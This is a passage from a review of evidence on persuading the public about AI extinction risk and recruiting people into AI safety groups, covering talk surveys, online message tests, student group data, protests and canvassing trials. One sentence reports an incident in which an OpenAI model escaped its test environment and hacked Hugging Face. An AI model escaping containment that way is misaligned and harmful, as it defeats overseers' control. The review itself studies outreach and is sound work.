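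The mean is a better guide, but it covers only 89 of the 180 people in the room. Their ratings rose by an average of 6.4 points. If nobody else changed their mind, the mean rise across the whole room was about three points. The true figure could be even lower, since people who left early may have been unimpressed. The ratings of the other 91 would have had to fall by about six points on average to cancel the rise completely, which seems unlikely when only six of the 89 moved down at all.

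### Newcomers and experts

The second survey also asked how much people had heard or read about the argument before that day.

| Had heard or read | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | — |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
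| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the arguments themselves changed people's ratings. Someone who has read a lot about AI risk has probably seen most of Soares's points already, while a newcomer has more to learn from them. Politeness alone explains the pattern less well, unless newcomers are also more polite.

But the order of the questions weakens this evidence. People rated their earlier knowledge only after the event. Someone surprised by Soares may have realised how little they had known and ticked "a little", while someone who heard nothing new may have ticked "a great deal". Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from how the event affected people's ratings of their earlier knowledge. Asking this in the first survey would have avoided the problem.

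Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections like the one about learning from human writing. They rightly call the result tentative, because two people who changed their estimates at random would both lower them a quarter of the time. Some of the self-described experts may also have been keen readers rather than researchers.

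The newcomers, who had heard little about the argument, weren't much like the people who walk past a street table. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the event, they already put the risk at roughly even odds, which is unusual for people who know little about a danger and about as high as the rating from people who had heard a lot about the argument.

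### What 3,734 to 1 means

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. The ratio compares two explanations for the answers of the 35 people whose answers changed, 29 of them upward and 6 downward. If each person was equally likely to go up or down, the probability of any particular sequence of 29 rises and 6 falls is (1/2)³⁵, or about 1 in 34 billion. If each person instead had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, which is the figure that fits the result best, the same sequence has a probability of (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, or about 1 in 9.2 million. The second probability is about 3,734 times the first.

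The same method gives 512 to 1 for people who had heard a little, because nine of them changed their rating and all nine raised it (2⁹ = 512). It gives 4 to 1 for the experts.

These ratios are somewhat too high, because the favoured explanation was fitted to the same data it was tested on. A prediction made in advance that 70% of the movers would go up would have had a ratio of about 800 to 1. That is still strong evidence that the answers weren't coin tosses, but hardly anybody thinks they were, and the ratio doesn't show why people moved up. If all 29 people who raised their estimates had done so to please Soares, the ratio would still be 3,734 to 1.

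### Other explanations for the rise

Both authors were on stage, and one had written the book. An outside researcher would have had less reason to want a rise, and might have put less weight on the median. This doesn't mean the authors did anything wrong, and they publish enough detail for anyone to check the main calculations.

There was no control group, but this matters less than it would in a survey that follows up after a month, because little else could have changed the audience's minds within an hour. A control group would mainly have shown how much answers drift when people answer the same question twice. The six people whose ratings fell give a rough estimate of that drift. If drift is equally likely in both directions and explains all six falls, it also explains about six of the rises. That leaves about 23 people, a quarter of the 89, whose ratings the event itself raised in some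 way.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of those 23 may only have been giving the answer they thought the speakers wanted. Thirty-one people also became surer of their estimate, while 7 became less sure. People whose estimates went up tended to gain confidence, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that those people's beliefs had really changed. That may be right, but an hour with a confident author can also make people feel surer than they should.

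The other caveats are mostly about self-selection and whether another speaker would get the same result. The audience was unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' answers to a similar question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Before the event, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the event, the number who agreed rose only from 83 to 85, but the number who agreed strongly rose from 65 to 76.

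The survey still supports the modest conclusion that an hour with a well-prepared speaker can raise the risk estimates of people who are already worried, even when the moderator makes serious objections. This is relevant to groups that organise book talks, since they will often get a similar audience. The survey is much weaker evidence about what a stranger would think after two minutes at a table.

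### Early tests of articles and videos

Short texts are cheaper to test than talks because researchers can pay people to read them online. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group behind the Amsterdam debate, ran ten online surveys of 50 paid participants each in the United States and the Netherlands, showing each group a news article or video about AI and extinction. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They also ranked events that might cause extinction before and after, and about 40% moved AI up their list or added it afterwards.

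A follow-up by the Existential Risk Observatory in April 2023 tested seven items on 350 Americans. Estimates of the risk rose by between 4 and 11 points. The largest rise followed an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. One of the two smallest followed another Time article, co-written by the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten. Longer items and those from outlets that people trusted tended to do better. But with only 50 people for each item, a few extreme answers could change the order. A Fox News video raised the mean estimate by about eight points, roughly as much as an item from The Economist, but it raised concern the least.

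These studies had no control group either, and their participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The 6.8-point rise in the first study is close to the rise at Harvard, but both surveys could overstate the effect for the same reason, so the match isn't good evidence that either figure is right.

*Effective AI Outreach* describes a 2025 pilot with an even simpler design, in which Noah Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. One text reported that experts are worried, one explained how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, and one compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The fourth was a story in which people gradually lose control to AI. The whole survey, including the reading, took three minutes on average.

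Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 2% said they were less concerned. 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation. Wilson concludes that influencing people's views on these risks is "highly tractable".

That is far too confident. Wilson asked people after they read the text whether it had affected their concern, but didn't measure their concern beforehand. People are bad at judging this, and may say "yes" to be polite. The question also offered three answers for greater concern ("slightly", "moderately" and "much") and only one for less. Someone answering at random would have reported greater concern 60% of the time. Twenty of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and family, who had already heard a lot from him about AI.

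The comparison between the four texts is fairer because all the readers answered the same lopsided question. The story about losing control scored highest, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the text about literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. But with 25 readers per text, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Tests with a comparison group

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal series of polls from 2024. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh was presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music. It shouldn't persuade anyone, so the responses to it help show how much people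 change their answers for no good reason.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points. Two of them did worse than the music text, which people also rated third most compelling. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the exact order doesn't mean much. Still, the result for the music text is a reason to be cautious about any survey in which people simply rate an argument or say how it affected them.

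In an earlier round, 40 people saw the arguments with counterarguments listed under each one. Twenty-one lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. At Harvard, Kestin also gave counterarguments, but far more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The audiences were very different, but it may also matter that Soares was there to reply. One reader of the AI Impacts results suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which would be a good test of this idea. If the responses worked, groups would have less reason to keep sceptics off the stage, as long as their own speaker had time to answer.

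Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the three largest experiments in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

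Two of the experiments measured how likely or able people thought AI was to cause existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the existential headlines raised this rating by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, compared with the control group. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. When the later experiment asked the same thing on a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller and could be chance after allowing for the number of effects the researchers tested.

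Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, as critics like Roel Dobbe believe. They found no consistent evidence of this. In one experiment, the headlines about existential risk seemed to lower people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter, but this didn't happen again in the next experiment. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Activists who mention extinction while tabling probably don't need to worry that people will stop caring about deepfakes or jobs.

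In a smaller experiment on tone, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford, a researcher who posts under the name Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One was frightening, one emphasised hopeful efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group (about 27 people and 6 people, if the groups were equal in size). All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one did slightly better than the others, though that difference could be chance.

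Johanna asks readers to interpret the results cautiously because the study tested too many things without firm predictions. It also used only one article for each tone, so the frightening article may have worked because of one good example in it. Readers found that article less credible than the hopeful one, so a more credible frightening article might have worked even better.

Travis M. concludes in *What concerns people about AI?* that more detail about the dangers of AI doesn't meaningfully increase concern. In a randomised test in October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from misinformation to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 4. Half read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer texts, which wasn't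 a statistically significant difference.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds because even the comparison group had read about 16 possible dangers, so the test measured only the effect of the extra detail. Only a few of those dangers had much to do with extinction. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error was probably close to 0.2 points either way, so the true effect could be as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

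| Study | People | What they heard or read | Comparison | Change straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | A one-hour event | Same people before | +6.4 points out of 100 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 | One article or video | Same people before | +6.8 points out of 100 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 | One article or video | Same people before | About +4 to +11 points out of 100 |
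| Wilson | 100 | One short text | None | 79% said they were more concerned |
| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 | One argument | Same people before; a text about music | About +1.3 points out of 100 |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 7,800 in two experiments | Five headlines with opening lines | Random group that read no headlines | +0.25 to +0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Johanna | 1,200 | One article | Random control group | "Extremely high" risk: 9% instead of 2%, for the frightening article |
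| Travis M. | 403 | Long descriptions of 16 worries | Random group that read short definitions | +0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4 |

### Which arguments work best?

PauseAI tells volunteers to mention the gap between what experts say about AI and what most people know. The tests give this advice mixed support. Wilson's text on expert opinion came second of four, but the argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' polls. This may be because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, which reassured some participants, whose average estimate at the start was 24%. A volunteer who quotes 5% to someone who already fears 20% could have the same effect, and might do better to ask for the person's estimate first.

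Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the effect also depends on who is listening. In dial tests, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part. In July 2026 the consultancy's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

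Engagious gives no figures for what it calls a "sizable persuasive effect", and when it added the real incident it also changed other parts of the script, for example by openly acknowledging that the risk sounds like science fiction. A real incident would plausibly persuade people better than a prediction, and a randomised test of the old and new scripts in the same week would show how much the incident itself added.

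*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that stories about identifiable victims raised concern more than statistics about many victims, because people found the stories more vivid. However, the difference was tiny, with a coefficient of 0.06.

Some campaigners would rather not talk to the public about extinction at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk came fourth even among people aged 18 to 24, the group that student societies mostly want to reach. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast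 AI could improve, and struggle to relate an unprecedented disaster to their own lives.

Their data don't show that existential risk is an ineffective theme, as they claim. One message has to rank last even if all of them work. They tested which messages people preferred, and nobody rated the risk before or after reading one. The randomised experiments show that messages about extinction can raise people's estimates of that risk. A message about jobs may well get more people to sign a petition, but there is no reason to expect it to teach them that AI could escape human control. A group has to know whether it wants signatures or wants people to understand that risk before it can use the ranking.

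Higher estimates don't necessarily lead to political support either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People can also support regulation without a higher estimate. Participants in Engagious's first round supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A group that mainly wants support for rules on AI may not need to spend an hour raising someone's estimate from 50% to 57%.

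### Do the changes last?

None of the studies in the table reports surveying the same people again weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that were true of the Harvard event, the 6.4-point rise would shrink to about three points among the people who answered both surveys, and to less than two across the whole audience if nobody else had changed their rating. But newcomers might have become more worried over the following month if they read the book, or returned to their old view if they read a good rebuttal. To find out which was more common, an organiser would need people's permission to link their later answers to their earlier ones.

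### Public workshops

Workshops could plausibly have longer-lasting effects than headlines, because people spend more time on the subject and discuss it with others. The AI Safety Awareness Foundation runs them for the general public in American cities, and planned a nationwide workshop day for 27 April 2025. It recruited local volunteers to lead the sessions and told them they needed no prior knowledge of AI, because their role was to guide the discussion. The Foundation would supply slides, questions and training.

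No before-and-after figures from these workshops seem to be public. Wilson began working with the Foundation after his pilot and dropped any plans for a follow-up study. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that the workshops "could certainly benefit from data about effective messaging".

Workshops that use the same slides in many cities would be a good place to collect such data. The organisers could ask a random half of each audience about the risk on arrival and the other half at the end. The first half would serve as a control group, and nobody would have to answer twice. If individual estimates typically differ from the average by about 30 points, 100 people in each half would give a margin of error of about eight points for the difference between the halves, which is too wide to detect a rise like the one at Harvard. With 400 in each half, the margin would be about four points. A single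 workshop would therefore be too small, but a national workshop day might be large enough.

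## Do tables and events bring people into AI safety groups?

People can leave a table or a talk more worried about AI and never act on it. Before someone works on AI safety or runs a campaign, they usually have to meet a group, sign up, come to a first meeting, keep coming, and then decide to commit much more time. Some people drop out at every step, so even modest losses at each one can leave few people at the end.

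In an invented example, a student group hands out 1,000 flyers. Fifty people sign up (5%), 15 of them come to the first meeting (30%), 5 of those become regulars, and 1 regular later gets a job in AI safety. If the group could get 30 of the 50 people to the first meeting instead of 15, it could expect two careers. Handing out another 1,000 flyers would have the same effect, but at one flyer a minute that would take nearly 17 hours, while a volunteer could write personally to 50 people in an afternoon. However, the extra 15 people may be less keen than the first 15, who came without a reminder.

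In *Open Closed Mobilization patterns*, a study of the marches against the Iraq war in February 2003, Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) distinguish between telling people about a protest, motivating them to go, and helping them overcome practical barriers. A flyer mostly tells people about the protest. PauseAI thinks movements grow mainly through face-to-face contact, but its outline of how people join starts with social media, a newspaper article, a podcast or a web search. The newcomer then fills in a form on the website, and volunteers write to them and match them with a team. A conversation at a table can replace the web search, but someone still has to sign newcomers up, write to them and find them a team.

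### Where applicants come from

The clearest figures come from a related movement, effective altruism. Brown EA, the effective altruism group at Brown University, asked applicants to its introductory course how they had heard of it. A daily university email accounted for 38% of applications, the activities fair for 20%, Facebook for 17% and friends for 15%. The group had advertised in the email twice a week for a month, so the fair did well for a single event.

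The table alone didn't bring in that 20%, though. The group added the students who stopped there to its mailing list and sent each of them a personal email about the course. They would also have seen the daily email that goes to every Brown student. The group didn't publish how many people stopped at its table, so readers can't calculate the fair's conversion rate.

The Brown group's other attempts had mixed results. It emailed about 100 student societies, and about ten passed the message on. This raised summer applications by 20%, but the organisers stopped because mass emails were hurting their reputation. They also asked 30 professors for two minutes at the start of a lecture. Five agreed, and three people applied as a result. At Georgetown University, by contrast, one sympathetic professor may have brought in 5 to 10 of about 15 sign-ups.

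AI safety groups haven't published a similar breakdown, but some have ranked their methods. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes Lucy and Josh's first year running a group at the University of British Columbia. They met around 100 people interested in their programmes through stalls at two clubs' fairs, but the stalls took a long time and "often didn't reach the most promising people". Department newsletters worked best by far, and the founders only had to email the staff who ran them. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv say they also got the best return at Georgia Tech from mailing lists for particular degrees, followed by campus screens and word of mouth. They still recommend the first club fair of the year for meeting new undergraduates, who are often undecided about their careers and can help run a group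 for several years.

A computer science newsletter has an advantage for a group looking for future researchers, because nearly all its readers have some of the right skills. Those skills matter much less to a campaign group like PauseAI, which needs people who will march or write to a politician. The student groups' experience is therefore only weak evidence against campaigners using street tables.

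Events seem to recruit a larger share of the people they reach than tables do. Georgia Tech's group ran a track on testing language models at a campus hackathon, and about half of those who submitted a project went on to take its introductory course or become active members. A table probably couldn't match that rate, but these students had already put serious work into the subject. In British Columbia, more than 50 people came to the launch event and three offered to volunteer, two of whom were core members by the end of the year. In a vote at a workshop, six student organisers thought that talks and panels with good guests were effective for recruiting at the start of term, and four didn't.

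What a group advertises also affects who joins. The British Columbia group welcomed people worried about anything from deepfakes to extinction, and those focused on extinction were consistently outnumbered by members who wanted to discuss present-day problems. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

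### How many people stay

Several groups have published enough data to follow applicants through an introductory course. The oldest figures, from *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, cover autumn 2022, and the newest, from Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, cover the 2025–26 academic year.

| Course | Applied | Accepted or enrolled | Still taking part late in the course |
|---|---|---|---|
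| Harvard and MIT, 2022 | Over 230 | About 130 | About 60 |
| British Columbia, first term | 58 | 32 | At least 16 |
| Georgia Tech, technical | 238 | About 126 | About half |
| Georgia Tech, policy | 121 | About 43 | About 85% |

The groups caused much of the first drop by turning people away. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's group accepted about 80 of 244 applicants, and its organisers later thought they had missed several great ones for lack of room. PauseAI has a similar problem. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month, faster than the network can take them in, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. When a group already has a full waiting list, tabling achieves little unless it brings in more promising people than those already waiting. This doesn't apply to a new group that nobody has heard of.

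People continue to drop out after the course. Yixiong and Parv estimated that more than 90% of their organisers and active members had taken it, but that fewer than 20% of the people who took it became active members. They also ran research-skills study groups for about 40 people, only two of whom still work with the group.

Even so, more than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety in 2025–26, which the group calls an outlier year. Almost everyone who has found such a position, or seems likely to, showed an interest in AI safety early on. The organisers concluded that they should focus on a few highly motivated people, mainly through one-to-one meetings, rather than try to reach many people.

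This makes recruiting look more like finding people than converting them, which is also how PauseAI describes handing out flyers ("Go find your people!"). But organisers give more attention to students who seem keen from the start, recommending them for projects, sending them to workshops and telling them about jobs. Some of those students may have gone further because of this help, and quieter students might have done just as well with it.

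### The British Columbia surveys

Josh, one of the two founders in British Columbia, had hoped that hearing strong arguments about AI risk might be enough to lead many students into AI safety, because he thought students often put little thought into choosing a career. To test this, he and his colleagues surveyed participants anonymously after the first and last of the course's seven sessions. Participants rated their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" from 1 to 5.

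The mean was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered after the first session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered after the last. The median was 3.5 both times, and half of the respondents agreed with the sentence (11 of 22, then 8 of 16). Josh took this as evidence against his hypothesis. He thought the course might have had a modest effect on career plans but probably not a big one, and he hadn't noticed people changing their plans while he was leading sessions.

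Even the small rise in the mean could come entirely from people dropping out. The 22 answers to the first survey add up to 75 points, and the 16 answers to the last add up to 59. If those 16 people were all among the original 22 and none of them changed their answer, the six missing people gave 16 points between them, or about 2.7 each. Students who lean slightly against a career in AI safety are the kind of people who might skip the last session. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to check.

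However, the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The margin of error on the difference is probably about 0.6 points either way. The group also took its first measurement after a session, so the surveys would miss any change of mind that evening. They cover only one term because Josh forgot to repeat them in the next.

Josh gives some reasons why a student could accept everything in the course and still mark a 3. Paid jobs in AI safety are scarce and competitive, Vancouver has no major employer in the field, and some students have family or financial reasons to choose a safer career. He also suspects that people need months or years to take in the arguments fully. But the students made little use of easier opportunities either. Nobody completed an optional project that the group offered over a break, and only two people came to a later one-day event, which the organisers had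 scheduled for the week before final exams.

About seven of the roughly 50 people who took part in the group's programmes that year now work in AI safety. That is a high proportion for a student club, and Josh guesses that the group helped cause at least some of those career decisions. But half of the people who answered the first survey already intended to work in AI safety after a single session, so several of the seven might have done so without the group.

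### Friends, flyers and protests

A speaker at the San Francisco march in March 2026 noticed that nearly everyone there seemed to know someone else who was going. The speaker compared organising a protest to finding an audience for your band at the local bar, where cool posters don't draw strangers and the first people to come are those you can persuade, followed by their friends.

The speaker was giving an impression, not a survey result, and people who know someone at a march may have come for other reasons. People around San Francisco who worry about AI often know each other, so someone who came because of a flyer would probably have had a friend there anyway. One marcher replied that they went partly because of the list of speakers.

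Older research on social movements does support the speaker, though. Da Rui and Fournes, who work for PauseAI's international organisation, cite a study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before, rather than in how strongly they believed. Da Rui and Fournes add that easier actions can spread through weak ties and broad publicity. If they are right, organisers can collect signatures from strangers at a table, but those strangers will rarely become committed volunteers until they have made friends in the group. The Harvard and MIT organisers saw more people drop out at MIT, and one reason they suggested was that fewer groups of friends had joined together there.

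PauseAI still uses flyers to attract strangers to its events. When it starts a local group in Germany, an experienced volunteer travels to the city and helps with flyering and online publicity for the first event. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, finds it much easier to get people to sign up for a speaker event or conference than for a protest, so he invites those who sign up to register for a protest held around the same time.

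In London, far more people have signed up for a protest than regularly help behind the scenes. More than 100 people signed up for a protest in June 2025 and about 75 came, according to a reader's comment on *One year of PauseAI UK* that Miller broadly accepted. He counts maybe 100 volunteers who fairly reliably take part when asked, and around 20 who help behind the scenes for more than three hours a month. He says turnout always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising, and that a protest in February 2025 was small because he had been busy. This is some evidence that outreach works, but it doesn't separate the effect of flyers from that of emails or personal invitations.

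A few people seem to have entered the field through activism. In an online discussion, a PauseAI supporter wrote that PauseAI had led several talented researchers they knew into alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The supporter didn't name the researchers or explain how this happened.

Will Petillo told Haimes in a May 2025 podcast interview, *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, that he saw a link on Twitter about a protest in California. He couldn't attend and feared that it would backfire, so he joined PauseAI's chat server, partly to argue. He then worked on technical safety for a while, building a tool for testing AI algorithms in simple simulated worlds. Later he decided that policy mattered more and started helping new PauseAI members get started.

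The protest had therefore drawn in someone who didn't attend it. But Petillo had first read about AI risk 10 or 15 years earlier, ChatGPT had made the danger seem much closer, and he was burnt out on making video games. The protest gave him a way to get involved at the right moment, when he was already worried. Neither a head count of the march nor a survey of the people who took a flyer would have included him.

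### Who would have joined anyway?

If PauseAI had asked Petillo how he heard about it, he could truthfully have answered "Twitter", but that wouldn't have shown whether he would have found another group a month later. In Vancouver, Lucy happened to tell a man at a dance class what she expected from AI. He already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later won places on two competitive research programmes. A survey of how people found the group would count him under word of mouth, even though he was a strong candidate before he met her.

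Brown's organisers saw the same problem when they offered a sticker to anyone who referred a friend and a mug to whoever referred the most. Only six people submitted a friend's name, and the organisers thought those six would probably have told their friends about the course anyway.

The answers can also understate a table's effect. Someone may take a flyer in September, forget about it, look the group up after a news story in November and write "Google" on the form.

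Choosing at random which places get a table would avoid both problems. Suppose, in another invented example, that a university has 20 similar halls of residence. The group draws ten at random, puts a table outside each for a day, and asks every applicant which hall they live in. It receives 14 applications from the halls with a table and 10 from the others. Twelve of the 14 applicants say they heard about the course at the table. Going by those answers, the tables brought in 12 applications, but the comparison suggests that they added only about 4 and that the other 8 people would have applied anyway.

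With so few applications, a gap of four could easily be due to chance. The group would need nearly 300 applications to reliably detect a difference of the same proportion, even if the halls were otherwise alike. Georgia Tech's group received about 360 in 2025–26, so a large group could get enough in a year, and smaller ones could pool their results. The organisers should also count how many applicants from each set of halls are still active a year later, in case people who came because of the table leave sooner.

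Groups with too many applicants could test their courses in a similar way. They could accept the strongest candidates as usual, choose among borderline applicants by lottery, and ask everyone in the lottery a year later what they were doing. That would show whether the course changes careers or mostly attracts people who were going to work on AI safety anyway.

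## What do trials in other causes show about street conversations, leaflets and protest?

For other causes, researchers have run many randomised trials of conversations, leaflets and news of protests, and have mostly found small effects or none. The best evidence of lasting persuasion comes from long doorstep conversations, which are quite unlike most exchanges at a street table.

### Conversations on the doorstep

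In deep canvassing, a canvasser and a resident have a long, non-judgmental conversation at the resident's door and exchange personal experiences. The method became well known partly because of a study that turned out to be unreliable. In 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that one short conversation could have a lasting effect on people's opinions about gay marriage. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found serious problems with the study when they tried to repeat it.

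The journal *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), LaCour had admitted falsifying some details, including how he collected the data. PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reports that he denied other accusations but said he couldn't prove his case because the original data no longer existed. By the time of the retraction, gay rights campaigners abroad were already using the paper as a template. If an AI safety group announces a striking result from tabling, other groups should ask to see the data before copying its approach.

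Broockman and Kalla ran their own trial in Miami in June 2015, with canvassers from the organisation LaCour had studied and a local partner. They invited 68,378 registered voters by post to take an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned half of the 1,825 who answered to a conversation about transgender people and the other half to one about recycling. Fifty-six canvassers then visited unannounced, and 501 of the voters came to the door.

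The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers explained that voters might have to decide whether to keep a local law against discrimination, asked for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to compare that experience with a transgender person's.

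Afterwards, voters who had this conversation felt about ten points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale from 0 to 100, than voters who had talked about recycling. They were still more accepting three months later, when 385 of the 501 voters answered the last survey. Novice canvassers were as effective as experienced ones.

Support for the law, however, didn't differ between the groups after three days or three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question at six weeks. A difference of 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3 then appeared. They had registered this plan in advance, which makes the result more believable.

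### Which part of the conversation matters?

The Miami conversation combined information, arguments, stories and patient listening, so nobody could tell which of them had worked. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three later experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers only gave arguments, while others gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the voter and listened without judging.

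Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories and the listening made people's attitudes more favourable for at least four months, with an effect size of 0.08. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. When half of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect size of 0.08 is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 54%. In two further experiments, conversations about transgender people had effect sizes of 0.08 face to face and 0.04 by telephone.

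These effects look much smaller than the one in Miami. If warmth ratings there had a standard deviation of about 25 points, a ten-point rise was an effect size of 0.4. The later experiments covered different topics and used different measures, which may explain some of the difference. But small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, and the Miami trial had only about 200 people per group. An AI safety group that trained its volunteers thoroughly should therefore hope for an effect closer to four points than to twenty.

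Kalla and Broockman think arguments often fail because people don't like admitting they were wrong or feeling manipulated. If they are right, that is a problem for a table with a "Change my mind" sign, which invites an argument. But most Americans had heard the arguments about immigration many times and had taken a side. Few people have much pride at stake in the view that AI is safe, and many have never heard the case against it. An argument could well work better on them, as it seemed to with the newcomers at the Harvard talk.

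Personal stories about AI risk are also harder to find. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) distinguish three kinds of storytelling and find support for one they call perspective-getting, hearing about the experiences of someone from the group that faces prejudice. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so volunteers can't offer a firsthand account of it. They could describe how they came to worry about AI, or ask when the passer-by last had to trust a machine they didn't understand, but no trial shows that this would change anyone's estimate of the risk. Reducing prejudice also differs from convincing someone of a prediction.

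A street conversation usually lacks the other features of deep canvassing too. The Miami canvassers were trained and had ten minutes with people at their own front doors. A passer-by may give a volunteer two minutes on the way to a lecture, with friends waiting. PauseAI's advice to ask what people think and acknowledge their concerns resembles part of deep canvassing, so a volunteer who gets a long conversation could come fairly close to it. The usual pitch and flyer are more like ordinary political campaigning.

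### Ordinary campaigning

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact changes which candidate Americans vote for in a general election, and found an average effect of zero. They also ran nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence about personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

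They found two kinds of exception. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign made an unusual effort to find persuadable voters. Contacting people long before the election also had an effect when it was measured immediately, but this effect faded.

The first exception suggests that trials can help groups find people who are open to persuasion. Working America, an organisation that canvasses voters, ran early experiments for this purpose and then visited more people like those who had been persuaded. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters from polls and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). AI safety groups choose their audiences mostly by experience, and they could be missing people who would listen.

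As with televised election debates, an average of zero is probably too pessimistic for AI, because voters already know far more about the candidates than most passers-by know about AI risk. The second exception is a closer match, because voters contacted early have also had less time to form a firm opinion. If the comparison holds, a group should expect a change on the day and a much smaller one a few months later.

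### Leaflets against eating meat

The closest match to a campus table comes from campaigning against meat eating. For *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021), researchers set up a booth at a US college in 2019 and recruited 685 students as they walked past. They randomly gave each student one of two pamphlets. One, from the activist group Vegan Outreach, described how factory farms treat animals and asked readers to stop eating meat. The other criticised cruel dog breeders and didn't mention food.

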